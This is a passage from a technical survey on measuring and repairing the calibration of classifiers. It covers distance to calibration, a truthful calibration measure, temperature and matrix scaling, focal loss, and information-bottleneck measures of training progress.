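Each allowed function w takes values between −1 and 1, and its values at any two predictions differ by no more than the predictions themselves do. Without the second condition, the formula would give the ECE. The condition forces w to give nearby predictions similar weights, so the error is only about 0.0005 in the two-input example. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) calls this error measure the best approximation to the true distance in an information-theoretic sense.

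For developers who use bins, Błasiok and colleagues suggest adding the bin width to the ECE. Apart from sampling error, the sum is never lower than the distance to calibration. With 15 equal-width bins, this adds about 0.067, which is often more than the ECE itself.

But a small distance to calibration doesn't guarantee good decisions. Suppose the model swaps its two outputs, giving 0.501 to the input that is always in class 0 and 0.499 to the other. It is still only 0.001 away from a calibrated model, but anyone who acts on the class it rates more probable will be wrong every time. ECE does detect this problem, with a value of 0.501. *Smoothed Elicitation Complexity for Approximate Γ-calibration of Discrete Classification Tasks* (2026) describes the same trade-off: ECE can't be tested reliably with finite samples, while distance to calibration can be tested but gives no guarantee about decisions.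 *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) develops measures meant to be testable and also give guarantees about decisions.

### A truthful measure

Most calibration measures can also give a forecaster a lower error for withholding what they know. Suppose 1,000 patients have true risks spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A doctor who reports every risk exactly will have an ECE of about 0.48 without binning, because each patient has a different risk and forms a separate group. A doctor who reports 0.5 for everyone will have an ECE of about 0.013. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025), the source of this example, proves that for all calibration measures known before the one it introduces, replacing every forecast with the average forecast never raises the measured error, whatever the outcomes.

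Their alternative is the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB). It splits the predictions at a random point q between 0 and 1, adds up the errors f(x) − y on each side, and averages over q:

ATB = E[(L² + H²)/n²]

L is the sum of the errors for predictions below q, and H is the sum for the rest. The measure is truthful, meaning that reporting the true probabilities minimizes its expected value. If p is a patient's true risk, chance contributes the sum of p(1 − p) over all patients, divided by n², to the expected ATB. Because the variances of independent outcomes add up, this amount is the same whatever the forecaster reports. The remainder depends on the reports and is zero when they equal the true risks.

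In the example, the honest doctor's expected ATB is about 0.00024 and the other doctor's is about 0.00025. The honest doctor now scores better, but only slightly, because always saying 0.5 is also nearly calibrated. ATB therefore removes the incentive to hide information, but having more information may barely improve the score. It also applies only to two classes. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) shows that applying a truthful two-class measure to a model's confidence doesn't give a truthful measure for many classes, and constructs multi-class measures that are truthful.

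### Measuring how much recalibration lowers the loss

Calibration error can also be measured without bins, using the previous section's estimate of how much recalibration lowers the loss. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, call this the calibration loss and recommend it over ECE. It works for any number of classes and measures the improvement a developer would get by adding a recalibration step. That step would lower A's cross-entropy by 31% and C's by about 2%.

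The recalibration function must be trained on different examples from those used to measure the loss, or it will fit the noise in those examples. If the function is too simple, the estimated calibration loss will be too low.

ECE itself isn't part of any ordinary proper loss, because it uses absolute gaps. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, got around this by letting the loss depend on the prediction. For two classes, they fit a recalibration function g and then average

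sign(g(f(x)) − f(x)) × (y − f(x))

over examples that they did not use to fit g. Only the direction of each correction matters. If g correctly identifies which predictions are too high and which are too low, the expected result is the true ECE without binning, and any mistakes lower it. The estimate is therefore never too high on average, unlike binned ECE. On test problems built from real classifiers, with known calibration error, the method was among the most accurate of 17 estimators for two classes and the most accurate of five for more classes.

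### Does a lower calibration error mean a better model?

The last row of this table is a model that always outputs the class frequencies, when the two classes are equally common.

| Model | Accuracy | Cross-entropy (nats) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.470 | 0.090 |
| B | 88% | 0.367 | 0 |
| C | 85% | 0.271 | 0.016 |
| Class frequencies | 50% | 0.693 | 0 |

ECE ranks B above C, although C has a much lower loss, and it gives B the same score as a model that ignores the input. These ECE values are exact, so better estimation wouldn't change the result. Because ECE can favor a model that ignores the input, selecting checkpoints by ECE can pick an untrained network, as it did on OfficeHome.

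A model can be wrong every time and still have almost no ECE if there are many classes. Chidambaram and Ge describe a model that always picks a wrong class, with confidence just above 1/K, where K is the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, its ECE is about 0.001, but its Brier score is about 1.

Panchenko and colleagues showed that a consistently overconfident model's ECE can't exceed its error rate, which makes ECE harder to compare between models with different accuracies. Such a model with 99% accuracy has an ECE of at most 0.01, even if it assigns probability 1 to every prediction and so has an infinite cross-entropy. A less accurate model can have a higher ECE even if its predicted probabilities are much less extreme.

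Papers often report accuracy beside ECE, but this doesn't solve the problem. Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that rely mainly or entirely on this pair. Judged by accuracy and ECE, their trick of giving every image the same confidence beat temperature scaling, which had an ECE of 2.59%, but the trick's cross-entropy was about two and a half times as high. Chidambaram and Ge recommend always reporting a proper loss together with the calibration error derived from it, so that readers can see whether a better-calibrated model became worse at separating the examples.

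Ferrer and Ramos argue that calibration measures "should play no role in the assessment of posterior quality". If one model has lower calibration error and another has a lower error rate, those two figures aren't enough to choose between them, but a proper loss is. They would use calibration loss only during development, to decide whether a model needs recalibration. Their argument is strong for choosing between finished models, provided the loss reflects what users need.

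### When calibration matters by itself

Calibration matters in itself when people act on a model's probabilities and can't correct them. If the model is perfectly calibrated, a user can treat its outputs as the true probabilities, and no other decision rule based on those outputs will do better on average. The user can also calculate the expected loss of a decision in advance. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) emphasises that such guarantees hold for every loss function, so the developer needn't know how each user weighs different mistakes.

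Suppose A is a spam filter, and 90% of the emails to which it gives a 99% chance of being spam are spam. With the deletion threshold of 0.8 from the earlier example, the miscalibration does no harm, because the true probability is also above the threshold. If deleting an ordinary email is 19 times as bad as letting spam through, the threshold rises to 0.95. The user then still deletes these emails, which does an average harm of 0.1 × 19 = 1.9 per email, while keeping them would do an average harm of 0.9.

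This supports part of each position. Ferrer and Ramos point out that a somewhat miscalibrated model can still lead to good decisions, as it does with the threshold of 0.8. When the costs are known, a developer can measure the average cost of the resulting decisions, which is itself a proper loss, and doesn't need ECE. When many users will apply thresholds that the developer doesn't know, low calibration error protects them in a way that one average loss can't. The developer still needs the loss, because calibration error doesn't measure how useful the predictions are.

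### When does minimizing a proper loss yield calibration?

A proper loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones, but a real model may be unable to represent them. For example, the one-weight classifier from earlier is badly miscalibrated even at the weight that minimizes its cross-entropy, where it gives nine examples of class 1 a probability of only 0.485 of being in that class.

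Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues found in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no remapping of its outputs would lower its expected loss. A model can meet this condition even if its loss is far from the lowest possible. The one-weight classifier fails it because changing its output of 0.485 to 1 would lower its loss. However, the model can't make that change without also affecting its output for the outlier.

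For models that are only nearly calibrated, they considered relabellings that add a smooth correction to each output. The post-processing gap is the largest reduction in expected squared error, (y − f(x))², that such a correction can achieve. They proved that

(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error

If no smooth correction to the predicted probabilities can lower the squared error by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. A similar result holds for cross-entropy when the corrections are applied to the logits.

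This suggests why some large networks are well calibrated without special treatment. A few extra layers could apply a smooth correction, so a deep network that has trained well has probably already learned any such correction that would noticeably lower its loss. Błasiok and colleagues present this as a heuristic explanation, not a theorem about how networks train.

However, the condition applies to the loss on new data, while training lowers the loss on the training set. These two losses are nearly the same for very large data sets, but not for the small data sets that the image networks of 2017 fitted almost perfectly.

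## What can temperature scaling and changes to the training loss repair?

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one fitted number. This can remove most of the overconfidence that builds up during training, and it doesn't change which class the network predicts. Other recalibration methods fit more numbers, so they can correct errors that differ between classes, but they can also change the network's predictions. Changing the training loss can prevent miscalibration from developing, but it sometimes lowers accuracy.

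### Fitting the temperature

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the network, then hold its parameters fixed.
2. Run it on labelled examples that it did not train on, and store the logits.
3. Find the temperature T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on those examples when T divides all the logits.
4. Divide the logits of every new input by T before applying softmax.

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Checkpoint A from the earlier sections has a confidence of 0.99 on every example, so its two logits differ by ln(0.99/0.01), or 4.595. It is right 90% of the time, and a confidence of 0.90 requires a difference of ln 9, or 2.197. The best temperature is therefore 4.595/2.197, or about 2.09. This temperature reduces cross-entropy from 0.470 to 0.325 nats, which is A's refinement error, so no calibration error remains.

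Checkpoint C is slightly underconfident, and its best temperature is about 0.68. Scaling with this temperature raises C's confidence from 0.99 to 0.999 on the 60 examples it always gets right, and from 0.60 to 0.645 on the other 40. The value of 0.645 is too high, since C gets 62.5% of those 40 right. A single temperature can't fit both groups exactly, but the loss falls from 0.271 to 0.266, very close to C's refinement error of 0.265.

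### Why the fit is easy

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, analysed the method using the inverse temperature, β = 1/T. They showed that the held-out cross-entropy is a convex function of β, so a simple search can't get stuck at a false minimum. Its slope is

(observed loss − expected loss) / β

The observed loss is the cross-entropy on the actual labels. The expected loss is the average cross-entropy if the classes occurred with the probabilities the model gives. When the observed loss is higher, the model is too confident and β should fall. At the best temperature, the two losses are equal. For A, the expected loss is 0.056 nats and the observed loss is 0.470 before scaling, and both are 0.325 afterwards.

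Software can still fit the temperature badly, although the problem is simple. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) tested the original 2017 code on 1,365 combinations of tabular dataset and model. The code raised average cross-entropy by 0.028 nats because its search did not converge properly, while a better implementation lowered it by 0.015 nats. Its developers have since fixed the fault.

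Mattei and Loureiro also proved that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling that preserves the top class for every possible set of logits. A linear rescaling replaces each logit with a weighted sum of all the logits plus a constant. To preserve every top class, it must multiply all the logits by the same positive number. It can also add an equal amount to each logit, which doesn't change the softmax output. Any more flexible method must be nonlinear or risk changing some of the classifier's answers.

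Raising the temperature makes the predicted probabilities for an input more even, unless they are already equal. Among all lists of probabilities with the same entropy, the rescaled list is the closest to the original, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original list to the rescaled one.

### When the held-out set contains no mistakes

If the network classifies every held-out example correctly, the loss keeps falling as β grows, and the best temperature is zero. Every prediction then has a confidence of 1, and a single mistake on new data makes the cross-entropy infinite. A network with a true error rate of 1% has a 37% chance of making no mistakes on 100 examples, so a perfect score can easily occur on a small held-out set.

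Besides collecting more examples, Mattei and Loureiro suggest requiring β to be at most 1, so that scaling can never raise confidence. This is safe for overconfident networks but prevents scaling from helping underconfident ones, such as C or the newer image models that Hekler and colleagues tested. Another remedy is a form of Laplace smoothing, which treats each outcome as if it had occurred slightly more often than it did. This keeps the temperature above zero and still allows confidence to rise.

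### What one temperature cannot correct

Temperature scaling can't reduce refinement error or correct a bias towards one class. The fraud detector from an earlier section gave 20 payments a 55% chance of fraud when only 45% of them were fraudulent. No positive temperature can move a probability from one side of 50% to the other. The best temperature for all 100 payments is about 0.91, which raises the 55% to 55.5%, slightly further from 45%.

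Platt scaling solves this by adding an intercept:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

The log-odds are the logit of fraud minus the logit of no fraud. With a = 1.02 and b = −0.41, both of the detector's probabilities match the actual fraud rates, and accuracy rises from 88% to 90%.

Calibration errors can also differ between groups of people. Suppose a network has a confidence of 0.90 on every scan from two hospitals, but is right 95% of the time at one and 85% at the other. If the hospitals send equal numbers of scans, the network is calibrated overall and the fitted temperature is 1. Separate temperatures of about 0.75 and 1.27 would correct the confidence at each hospital, but only if the developer knows where each scan came from and has labelled examples from both hospitals.

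A temperature that suits one set of data may not suit another. If A's accuracy dropped to 70% on images from a new camera, its rescaled confidence would still be 0.90, and it would need a temperature of 5.4 instead of 2.09. In *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks* (2021), Karandikar, Cain and colleagues found this problem on increasingly corrupted CIFAR images. Networks trained with losses designed for calibration were better calibrated on these images than networks with ordinary training and temperature scaling, although the best loss varied between data sets.

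Mukhoti and colleagues tested whether networks trained on CIFAR-10 would be more uncertain about photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes. They measured the chance that a network's prediction had higher entropy for a random house number than for a random CIFAR-10 image. For a 110-layer ResNet trained with cross-entropy, this chance was 62% before temperature scaling and 60% after. For the same design trained with focal loss, described below, it was 91% before and after. The choice of loss mattered much less for a wide ResNet, which scored about 98% after scaling with either loss.

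### Recalibration with more parameters

Vector scaling and matrix scaling extend Platt's idea to many classes. With K classes, the three linear methods calculate the new logit of class k as follows:

| Method | New logit of class k | Numbers to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | zₖ / T | 1 |
| Vector scaling | aₖzₖ + bₖ | 2K |
| Matrix scaling | Σⱼ Wₖⱼzⱼ + bₖ | K(K + 1) |

For 1,000 classes, matrix scaling has to fit about a million parameters, often more than the number of held-out examples. Berta and colleagues introduced structured matrix scaling, which uses the same formula but applies temperature scaling first and then penalises departures from that solution. The penalties are heavier when there are many classes or few examples.

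Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, so a higher original probability can't receive a lower new one. With more than two classes, developers usually fit one function per class and rescale the results to add up to one. This can change which class has the highest probability. A step can also have a height of zero, so the method can assign zero probability to the true class of a later example.

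*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison, covering dozens of methods on nearly 2,000 combinations of data and model. The table shows average changes over 20 image experiments with more than two classes. Negative numbers are improvements, except in the accuracy column.

| Method | Cross-entropy (nats) | Brier score | ECE (points) | Accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
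| Temperature scaling | −0.54 | −0.041 | −8.6 | 0 |
| Vector scaling | −0.49 | −0.048 | −8.5 | +0.6 |
| Structured matrix scaling | −0.58 | −0.052 | −8.9 | +0.8 |
| Matrix scaling, no penalties | +7.63 | +0.101 | +4.2 | −4.4 |
| Isotonic regression | +0.12 | −0.042 | −7.3 | +0.2 |
| Binning, equal-sized bins | +0.17 | +0.051 | −6.7 | −10.9 |

Temperature scaling achieves over 90% of the best reduction in cross-entropy with a single number. Isotonic regression improves the Brier score about as much but makes cross-entropy worse, possibly because it occasionally produces probabilities of zero or nearly zero. The last method replaces each class's probability with the frequency of that class in its bin. It does well on ECE but reduces accuracy by almost 11 points. On eight ImageNet models, it lowered ECE by 2.8 points and accuracy by 74 points.

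Structured matrix scaling had the best average rank across the three main groups of multi-class experiments. Its inventors ran the benchmark, but the methods' code and the predictions are public, so others can check the result. Its advantage over temperature scaling varies a lot between networks. In the inventors' earlier tests on CIFAR-100, it lowered the loss of a 110-layer ResNet by 0.608 nats, compared with 0.602 for temperature scaling. For the much smaller LeNet, the reductions were 0.273 and 0.134 nats. Matrix scaling without penalties raised the ResNet's loss by 35 nats.

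Mattei and Loureiro recommend temperature scaling over matrix scaling for very accurate classifiers because temperature scaling can't change the predicted class. The benchmark results support this recommendation over matrix scaling without penalties. But structured matrix scaling changed some predicted classes and slightly raised average accuracy in all three groups, so keeping every prediction isn't always an advantage. On ImageNet, where full matrix methods were too slow to fit, temperature scaling lowered the loss by 0.040 nats and a penalised form of vector scaling lowered it by 0.041.

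For two-class tasks, the best methods on average were Platt scaling, Platt scaling with an added squared term, and beta calibration, which weights ln p and ln(1 − p) separately. Recalibration helped little when models were already well calibrated. Structured matrix scaling lowered the loss by only 0.001 nats on a group of advanced models for multi-class tabular data.

Nearly all the linear methods above choose their parameters by minimising cross-entropy. *h-calibration* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) argues that proper losses, such as cross-entropy, are prone to overfitting when used for recalibration. It proposes an objective that aims to keep calibration error within a chosen bound, and reports lower calibration error than earlier methods with no loss of accuracy. CalArena did not include this method. Overfitting is a serious concern for methods with thousands of parameters, but much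 less so for temperature scaling, which fits only one.

### Label smoothing and focal loss

Label smoothing changes the training target for class k from yₖ, which is 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others, to

(1 − ε) yₖ + ε/K

With ten classes and ε = 0.05, the target is 0.955 for the recorded class and 0.005 for each of the others. The loss on an example is lowest when the recorded class's logit is 5.25 above the rest.

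Focal loss keeps the original labels but gives less weight to examples the network already fits well. If p is the probability of the true class, the loss is

−(1 − p)^γ ln p

Focal loss with γ = 0 is cross-entropy. With γ = 3, the gradient with respect to the true class's logit is 0.4% as large as under cross-entropy when the model assigns that class probability p = 0.9, and about 29% larger than under cross-entropy when p = 0.1.

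Focal loss is not a proper loss. In a two-class task where the true probability is 0.9, the expected focal loss with γ = 3 is lowest at a prediction of about 0.65. A network trained with this loss on unlimited data would be badly underconfident. On a limited training set, this bias can offset the overconfidence that comes from memorising the labels, but the two are not guaranteed to cancel.

Mukhoti and colleagues used γ = 5 for examples with p below 0.2 and γ = 3 for the rest. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, ECE fell from 17.5% to 4.5%, and error barely changed, from 23.3% to 23.2%. ECE was lower than with cross-entropy in ten of 11 combinations of dataset and network. The exception was a two-class sentiment task on short texts, where the network became underconfident. Error was lower in six of the 11 and higher in five, by at most 1.3 points.

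Label smoothing with ε = 0.05 gave a smaller improvement on the same CIFAR-100 network, with an ECE of 7.8% and an error of 23.4%. On one CIFAR-10 network, it raised ECE from 3.2% to 4.3%.

### Adding a calibration term to the loss

A more direct approach is to penalise miscalibration during training:

training loss = ordinary loss + weight × calibration term

ECE works poorly as a calibration term in the training loss because its bins have sharp edges, so a small change in confidence usually leaves an example in the same bin. Karandikar and colleagues let each prediction belong partly to every bin. The share of a prediction with confidence c in a bin centred on ξ is proportional to exp(−(c − ξ)²/τ), where a smaller τ makes the bins sharper. Gradient descent can then lower an ECE calculated from these shares.

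Their other term, called soft AvUC, sorts predictions by whether they are right and whether they are certain:

ln(1 + (right but uncertain + wrong but certain) / (right and certain + wrong and uncertain))

Each name in the formula stands for a weighted count, with certainty measured on a smooth scale. The term is small when the network's correct predictions have high certainty and its wrong predictions have low certainty.

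On CIFAR-100, a wide ResNet trained with cross-entropy had 78.7% accuracy and an ECE of 9.1%. With focal loss plus soft AvUC, it had 78.1% accuracy and an ECE of 1.6%. On ImageNet, adding soft AvUC to cross-entropy lowered ECE from 3.8% to 2.3% and accuracy from 75.8% to 75.6%. These ECEs are the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so they aren't comparable with the ECEs in other papers. An older calibration term, MMCE, lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on CIFAR-100.

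### Does regularization leave less for recalibration to fix?

Temperature scaling takes so little computation that a fair comparison should allow it for every network. Wang, Feng and Zhang did this in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), and much of the advantage of regularized training disappeared. They trained a 32-layer ResNet on images and a smaller network on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts sorted by topic.

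| Data set | Training loss | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | cross-entropy | 90.5% | 6.4% | 0.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | label smoothing | 90.1% | 2.7% | 2.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | focal loss | 87.8% | 3.0% | 1.39% |
| CIFAR-100 | cross-entropy | 64.6% | 19.5% | 1.35% |
| CIFAR-100 | label smoothing | 63.7% | 2.3% | 1.37% |
| CIFAR-100 | focal loss | 60.4% | 2.3% | 2.14% |
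| 20 Newsgroups | cross-entropy | 72.9% | 20.8% | 3.11% |
| 20 Newsgroups | label smoothing | 72.8% | 5.9% | 5.22% |
| 20 Newsgroups | focal loss | 59.2% | 3.8% | 3.77% |

Networks trained with cross-entropy have the worst calibration on every data set before temperature scaling and the best afterwards, although their lead over label smoothing on CIFAR-100 is negligible. Wang and colleagues suggest that regularization discards information about which examples are hard. They recorded the point in training after which the network always classified each training image correctly, and treated images learned late as hard. Cross-entropy gave easy and hard images noticeably different logits, while label smoothing squeezed the logits into a narrow range, and temperature scaling can't separate examples that the network no longer distinguishes.

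They then tried the opposite of focal loss, −(1 + p)^γ ln p, which gives extra weight to examples the network already fits well. It generally made overconfidence worse, but after temperature scaling it gave a lower ECE than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. No single loss was best on every dataset. On 20 Newsgroups, ordinary focal loss with γ = 1 did best.

Mukhoti and colleagues had reached a different conclusion about focal loss a year earlier. After temperature scaling, their version of focal loss had a lower ECE than cross-entropy in all 11 comparisons, while label smoothing had a higher ECE in all 11. The two studies largely agree about label smoothing. They may disagree about focal loss because of differences in setup, since Mukhoti and colleagues used larger networks and varied γ between examples. Wang and colleagues used one γ per data set and chose it by its ECE before temperature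 scaling, so a different γ might have given a lower ECE after scaling.

Karandikar and colleagues also found that training for calibration can reduce ECE more than temperature scaling alone. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered the cross-entropy network's ECE to 5.4%, while the network trained with focal loss and soft AvUC had an ECE of 1.6% without scaling. Scaling that second network raised its ECE to 4.2%, because the temperature that minimizes cross-entropy doesn't always minimize ECE.

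The dispute continued after 2021. In their 2025 review, Huang and colleagues cite a dozen papers that report negative results for training methods meant to reduce overconfidence, and list lower accuracy as a common drawback. But the comparisons above rank recalibrated networks mainly by ECE, which doesn't measure whether a network can still distinguish easy examples from hard ones. Cross-entropy after recalibration would test Wang and colleagues' explanation more directly, because it rises when a network loses that ability.

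## Do rate-distortion measures track performance better than the loss?

Rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, relates how much information a description keeps (the rate) to how much it differs from the original (the distortion). Researchers have used it to study how neural networks compress their inputs and how simple their weights are. Some suggest that rate-distortion measures could help developers decide when to stop training, but none of the studies covered here tested whether these measures predict accuracy better than validation loss does. One part of the theory avoids a weakness of the loss, but developers can already estimate that part with temperature scaling.

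### Rate, distortion and mutual information

A JPEG file is smaller than the original photograph because it leaves out some detail. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the lowest rate that can keep the average distortion at or below D.

The theory measures rate as mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z)

H(X) is the entropy of the original X, and H(X | Z) is the average entropy that remains for someone who knows the description Z. If X is one of four equally likely classes, its entropy is 2 bits. A description that identifies the class carries 2 bits of information about it, and one that only narrows it down to two classes carries 1 bit. (One bit is 0.693 nats.)

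Bajić (2025), in *Rate-Accuracy Bounds in Visual Coding for Machines*, applied a standard result of the theory to classifiers. If there are K equally likely classes and distortion is the error rate, then

R(D) = log₂ K − h(D) − D log₂(K − 1)

where h is the two-outcome entropy, in bits. The formula holds up to an error rate of 1 − 1/K, which guessing achieves with no information at all. The first term is the number of bits needed to identify the class exactly. The other two are the saving from allowing errors. By Fano's inequality, they add up to the most uncertainty about the true class that can remain at that error rate.

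With 100 classes, identifying the class exactly takes 6.64 bits. Allowing a 20% error rate reduces this by 0.72 + 1.33 bits, to a minimum of about 4.6 bits. Bajić also showed that when the number of classes K is large, each extra bit can raise accuracy by roughly 1/log₂ K, or about 15 percentage points for 100 classes.

Real systems can be far from these limits. On ImageNet, identifying one of 1,000 classes takes about 10 bits, but at high accuracies, the best compression method that Bajić found for image classification used at least 100 times the minimum. A system's rate can therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy.

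### What distortion has to do with the loss

Suppose distortion is cross-entropy, Y is the true class and Z is the model's output. The lowest cross-entropy that anyone can reach using only Z is

H(Y | Z) = H(Y) − I(Y; Z)

This is the refinement error, so measuring distortion this way ignores miscalibration. The table shows the effect on the example checkpoints from earlier sections, assuming the two classes are equally common. The last column is R(D) for each checkpoint's error rate.

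| Checkpoint | Accuracy | Cross-entropy (nats) | Information about the class (nats) | Minimum for that accuracy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90% | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| Later | 92% | 0.378 | 0.414 | 0.414 |
| A | 90% | 0.470 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| B | 88% | 0.367 | 0.326 | 0.326 |
| C | 85% | 0.271 | 0.429 | 0.270 |

From early to later and from A to B, information about the class follows accuracy and the loss doesn't.

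Information doesn't track accuracy from A to C, because C's outputs also separate reliable predictions from unreliable ones and so carry about 0.16 nats more information than C's accuracy requires. If distortion is defined as the error rate instead, it tracks accuracy perfectly, but only because the error rate is one minus accuracy.

So a developer can get everything on the distortion side of the theory from accuracy and the rescaled loss. Anything rate-distortion measures add has to come from the rate, which is how much information the network keeps about its input or how many bits it takes to encode its weights.

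### The information bottleneck

Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced the information bottleneck in 2000. It looks for a description Z of the input X that keeps what is relevant to the class Y and discards the rest, by minimizing

I(X; Z) − β I(Y; Z)

The number β sets how much input information is worth keeping for each unit of information about the class.

Tishby's group later applied the idea to the hidden layers of neural networks and proposed that training has two phases. A layer first gains information about both the input and the class, then loses information about the input. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) describes the supposed benefit, which is that discarding irrelevant details reduces overfitting. If that were true, a fall in I(X; Z) could reveal progress late in training that a rising validation loss can hide.

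In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues found that the second phase depended on the network's activation function, the formula each neuron applies to its total input. They repeated the original experiment, in which a small network sorts 4,096 input patterns into two classes. Information about the input rose and then fell with tanh, which keeps every output between −1 and 1, but only rose with ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

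Their method of estimating the information explains this. They divided each neuron's output range into 30 equal bins and treated all values in a bin as identical, so growth in the weights alone can lower the estimate. For example, suppose a single tanh neuron's input follows a standard normal distribution. If its weight is 1, about 9% of its outputs fall in the two outermost bins. If its weight is 100, about 99% do, so the binned output nearly always takes one of two equally likely values and carries about 1 bit.

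This matters for the divergence between loss and accuracy because growing weights also make a network overconfident. In a two-class network, the probability of a class is (1 + tanh(m/2))/2, where m is its logit minus the other class's logit. Scaling up the logits can therefore push the probabilities into the outermost bins and lower the estimated information without changing any predicted class, so a developer could mistake growing overconfidence for useful compression.

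Saxe and colleagues also described linear networks that compute the same outputs but have different information estimates once noise is added to their hidden layers. These networks have the same loss and accuracy on any data set, so the difference in estimated rate can't indicate a difference in performance.

### When compression and test loss move together

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explained in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* why ordinary networks don't have a useful rate to measure. A tanh network without internal noise almost always gives different inputs at least slightly different hidden values, so in principle someone could recover the input exactly from those values. I(X; Z) is therefore always 12 bits for 4,096 equally likely inputs, and infinite if the inputs vary continuously. Since neither value changes with training, the changes in the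 binned estimates had to come from the binning.

They made the quantity meaningful by adding a little random noise to every hidden neuron during training and use. Inputs with nearly identical hidden values then become impossible to tell apart, so information falls when examples cluster together. They concluded that the earlier binned estimates had been tracking this clustering.

Their experiment is one of the few that show a rate and a test loss over the same training run. In a small tanh network, test loss rose from about epoch 3,200 until training ended, while two of the hidden layers were losing information about the input. When they trained the same design with a penalty that limited its weights, this compression almost disappeared and test loss didn't rise. The penalized network was also more accurate, at 98% compared with 97%.

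In this comparison, more compression went with worse loss and slightly worse accuracy, the opposite of what the theory suggests. But the comparison covers only two small networks, and the penalty could have affected compression and accuracy separately. The result shows that good performance doesn't require compression, but it doesn't show that compression is harmful.

Later estimates conflict:

- Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, adjusted the estimation method to each network's activity and found compression even without saturating activation functions. The amount varied greatly between random starting weights. Only compression in the last layer correlated positively with generalization.
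- *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports no compression phase in standard convolutional networks, even with tanh.

### A test on thousands of very wide networks

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding generalization error with input compression*, avoided the problem of infinite information by studying a mathematical idealization: an infinite collection of infinitely wide networks. The collection gives a range of outputs for each input, so the information is finite and they could bound it closely. They then tested a formula that is supposed to limit the generalization gap, the difference between training and test accuracy:

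gap < √((2^I(X; Z) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here n is the number of training examples, I(X; Z) is in bits, and δ is the allowed chance that the limit fails. With δ = 0.05, 1,000 examples and 7.75 bits, the gap should be below about 33 points. Once the information term dominates, every 2 extra bits double the limit.

They generated 900 models for each of five image collections and evaluated each at five points in training. Among models with no training errors, the rank correlation between the limit and the actual gap was between 0.19 and 0.39. This means the limit ranked roughly 60 to 70% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

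Training accuracy was often as useful as the limit for ranking generalization gaps. In the first experiment, which included models that still made training errors, the limit ranked the gaps better than training accuracy on two collections, about equally well on one and slightly worse on two. In the second, with fully trained models, training accuracy usually did better. Neither experiment compared the limit with validation loss. Both ranked these gaps rather than test accuracies, and a small gap does not imply high test accuracy, since a model that guesses at random has no gap.

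### Language-model training as lossy compression

In *Learning Is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) applied the information bottleneck to much larger models. They studied language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it, and asked how much the models' internal representations reveal about the current token, I(X; Z), and the next token, I(Y; Z).

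Ordinary binning would need too much memory, so they used an approximation called soft entropy. They rescaled each representation to length 1 and measured its similarity to 100 randomly chosen directions. A softmax turned the similarities into shares, which they averaged over many tokens to get a distribution for each layer. They then averaged the entropies of these distributions across layers. Repeating the calculation for each token separately gave H(Z | X), which they subtracted from the overall entropy to get the mutual information.

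The main measure is the ratio I(Y; Z)/I(X; Z). A ratio of 1 means everything the representations keep about the input is useful for predicting the output. During the training of OLMo2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, I(X; Z) and I(Y; Z) both rose at first. I(X; Z) then fell and the ratio moved towards 1, at about the time the loss on web text was levelling off. The ratio for a 1-billion-parameter version drifted slowly away from 1 later in training.

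They then compared 47 finished models from six families, using the average score on six benchmarks:

| Measure | Rank correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| Output information, I(Y; Z) | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Input information, I(X; Z) | −0.38 |
| Ratio of output to input information | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

The ratio correlates moderately with performance, but the correlation almost vanishes (0.07) on the instruction-following benchmark. The near-zero correlation for output information is surprising, because I(Y; Z) is the quantity most closely related to prediction loss. The estimate may be too coarse, since it ignores the length of each representation, and the correlations in the table use only one token of context on each side.

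Preference information, the best predictor, measures how much information the representations carry about whether human raters preferred or rejected a response, not how compressed the representations are. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that the preferred responses in their data were often more correct or more relevant, which may explain why this measure predicts scores in mathematics and factual knowledge.

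None of this establishes that the ratio tracks performance better than the loss does. Conklin and colleagues plotted the two against each other for OLMo2 7B but didn't test which better predicts benchmark scores. They suggest using the ratio to choose checkpoints or decide when to stop training, and leave testing this to future work. A correlation across 47 finished models is weak support for that use, since those models differ in size, data and design, while the checkpoints of one run differ mainly in how long they have trained.

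### Rate-distortion curves for image classification

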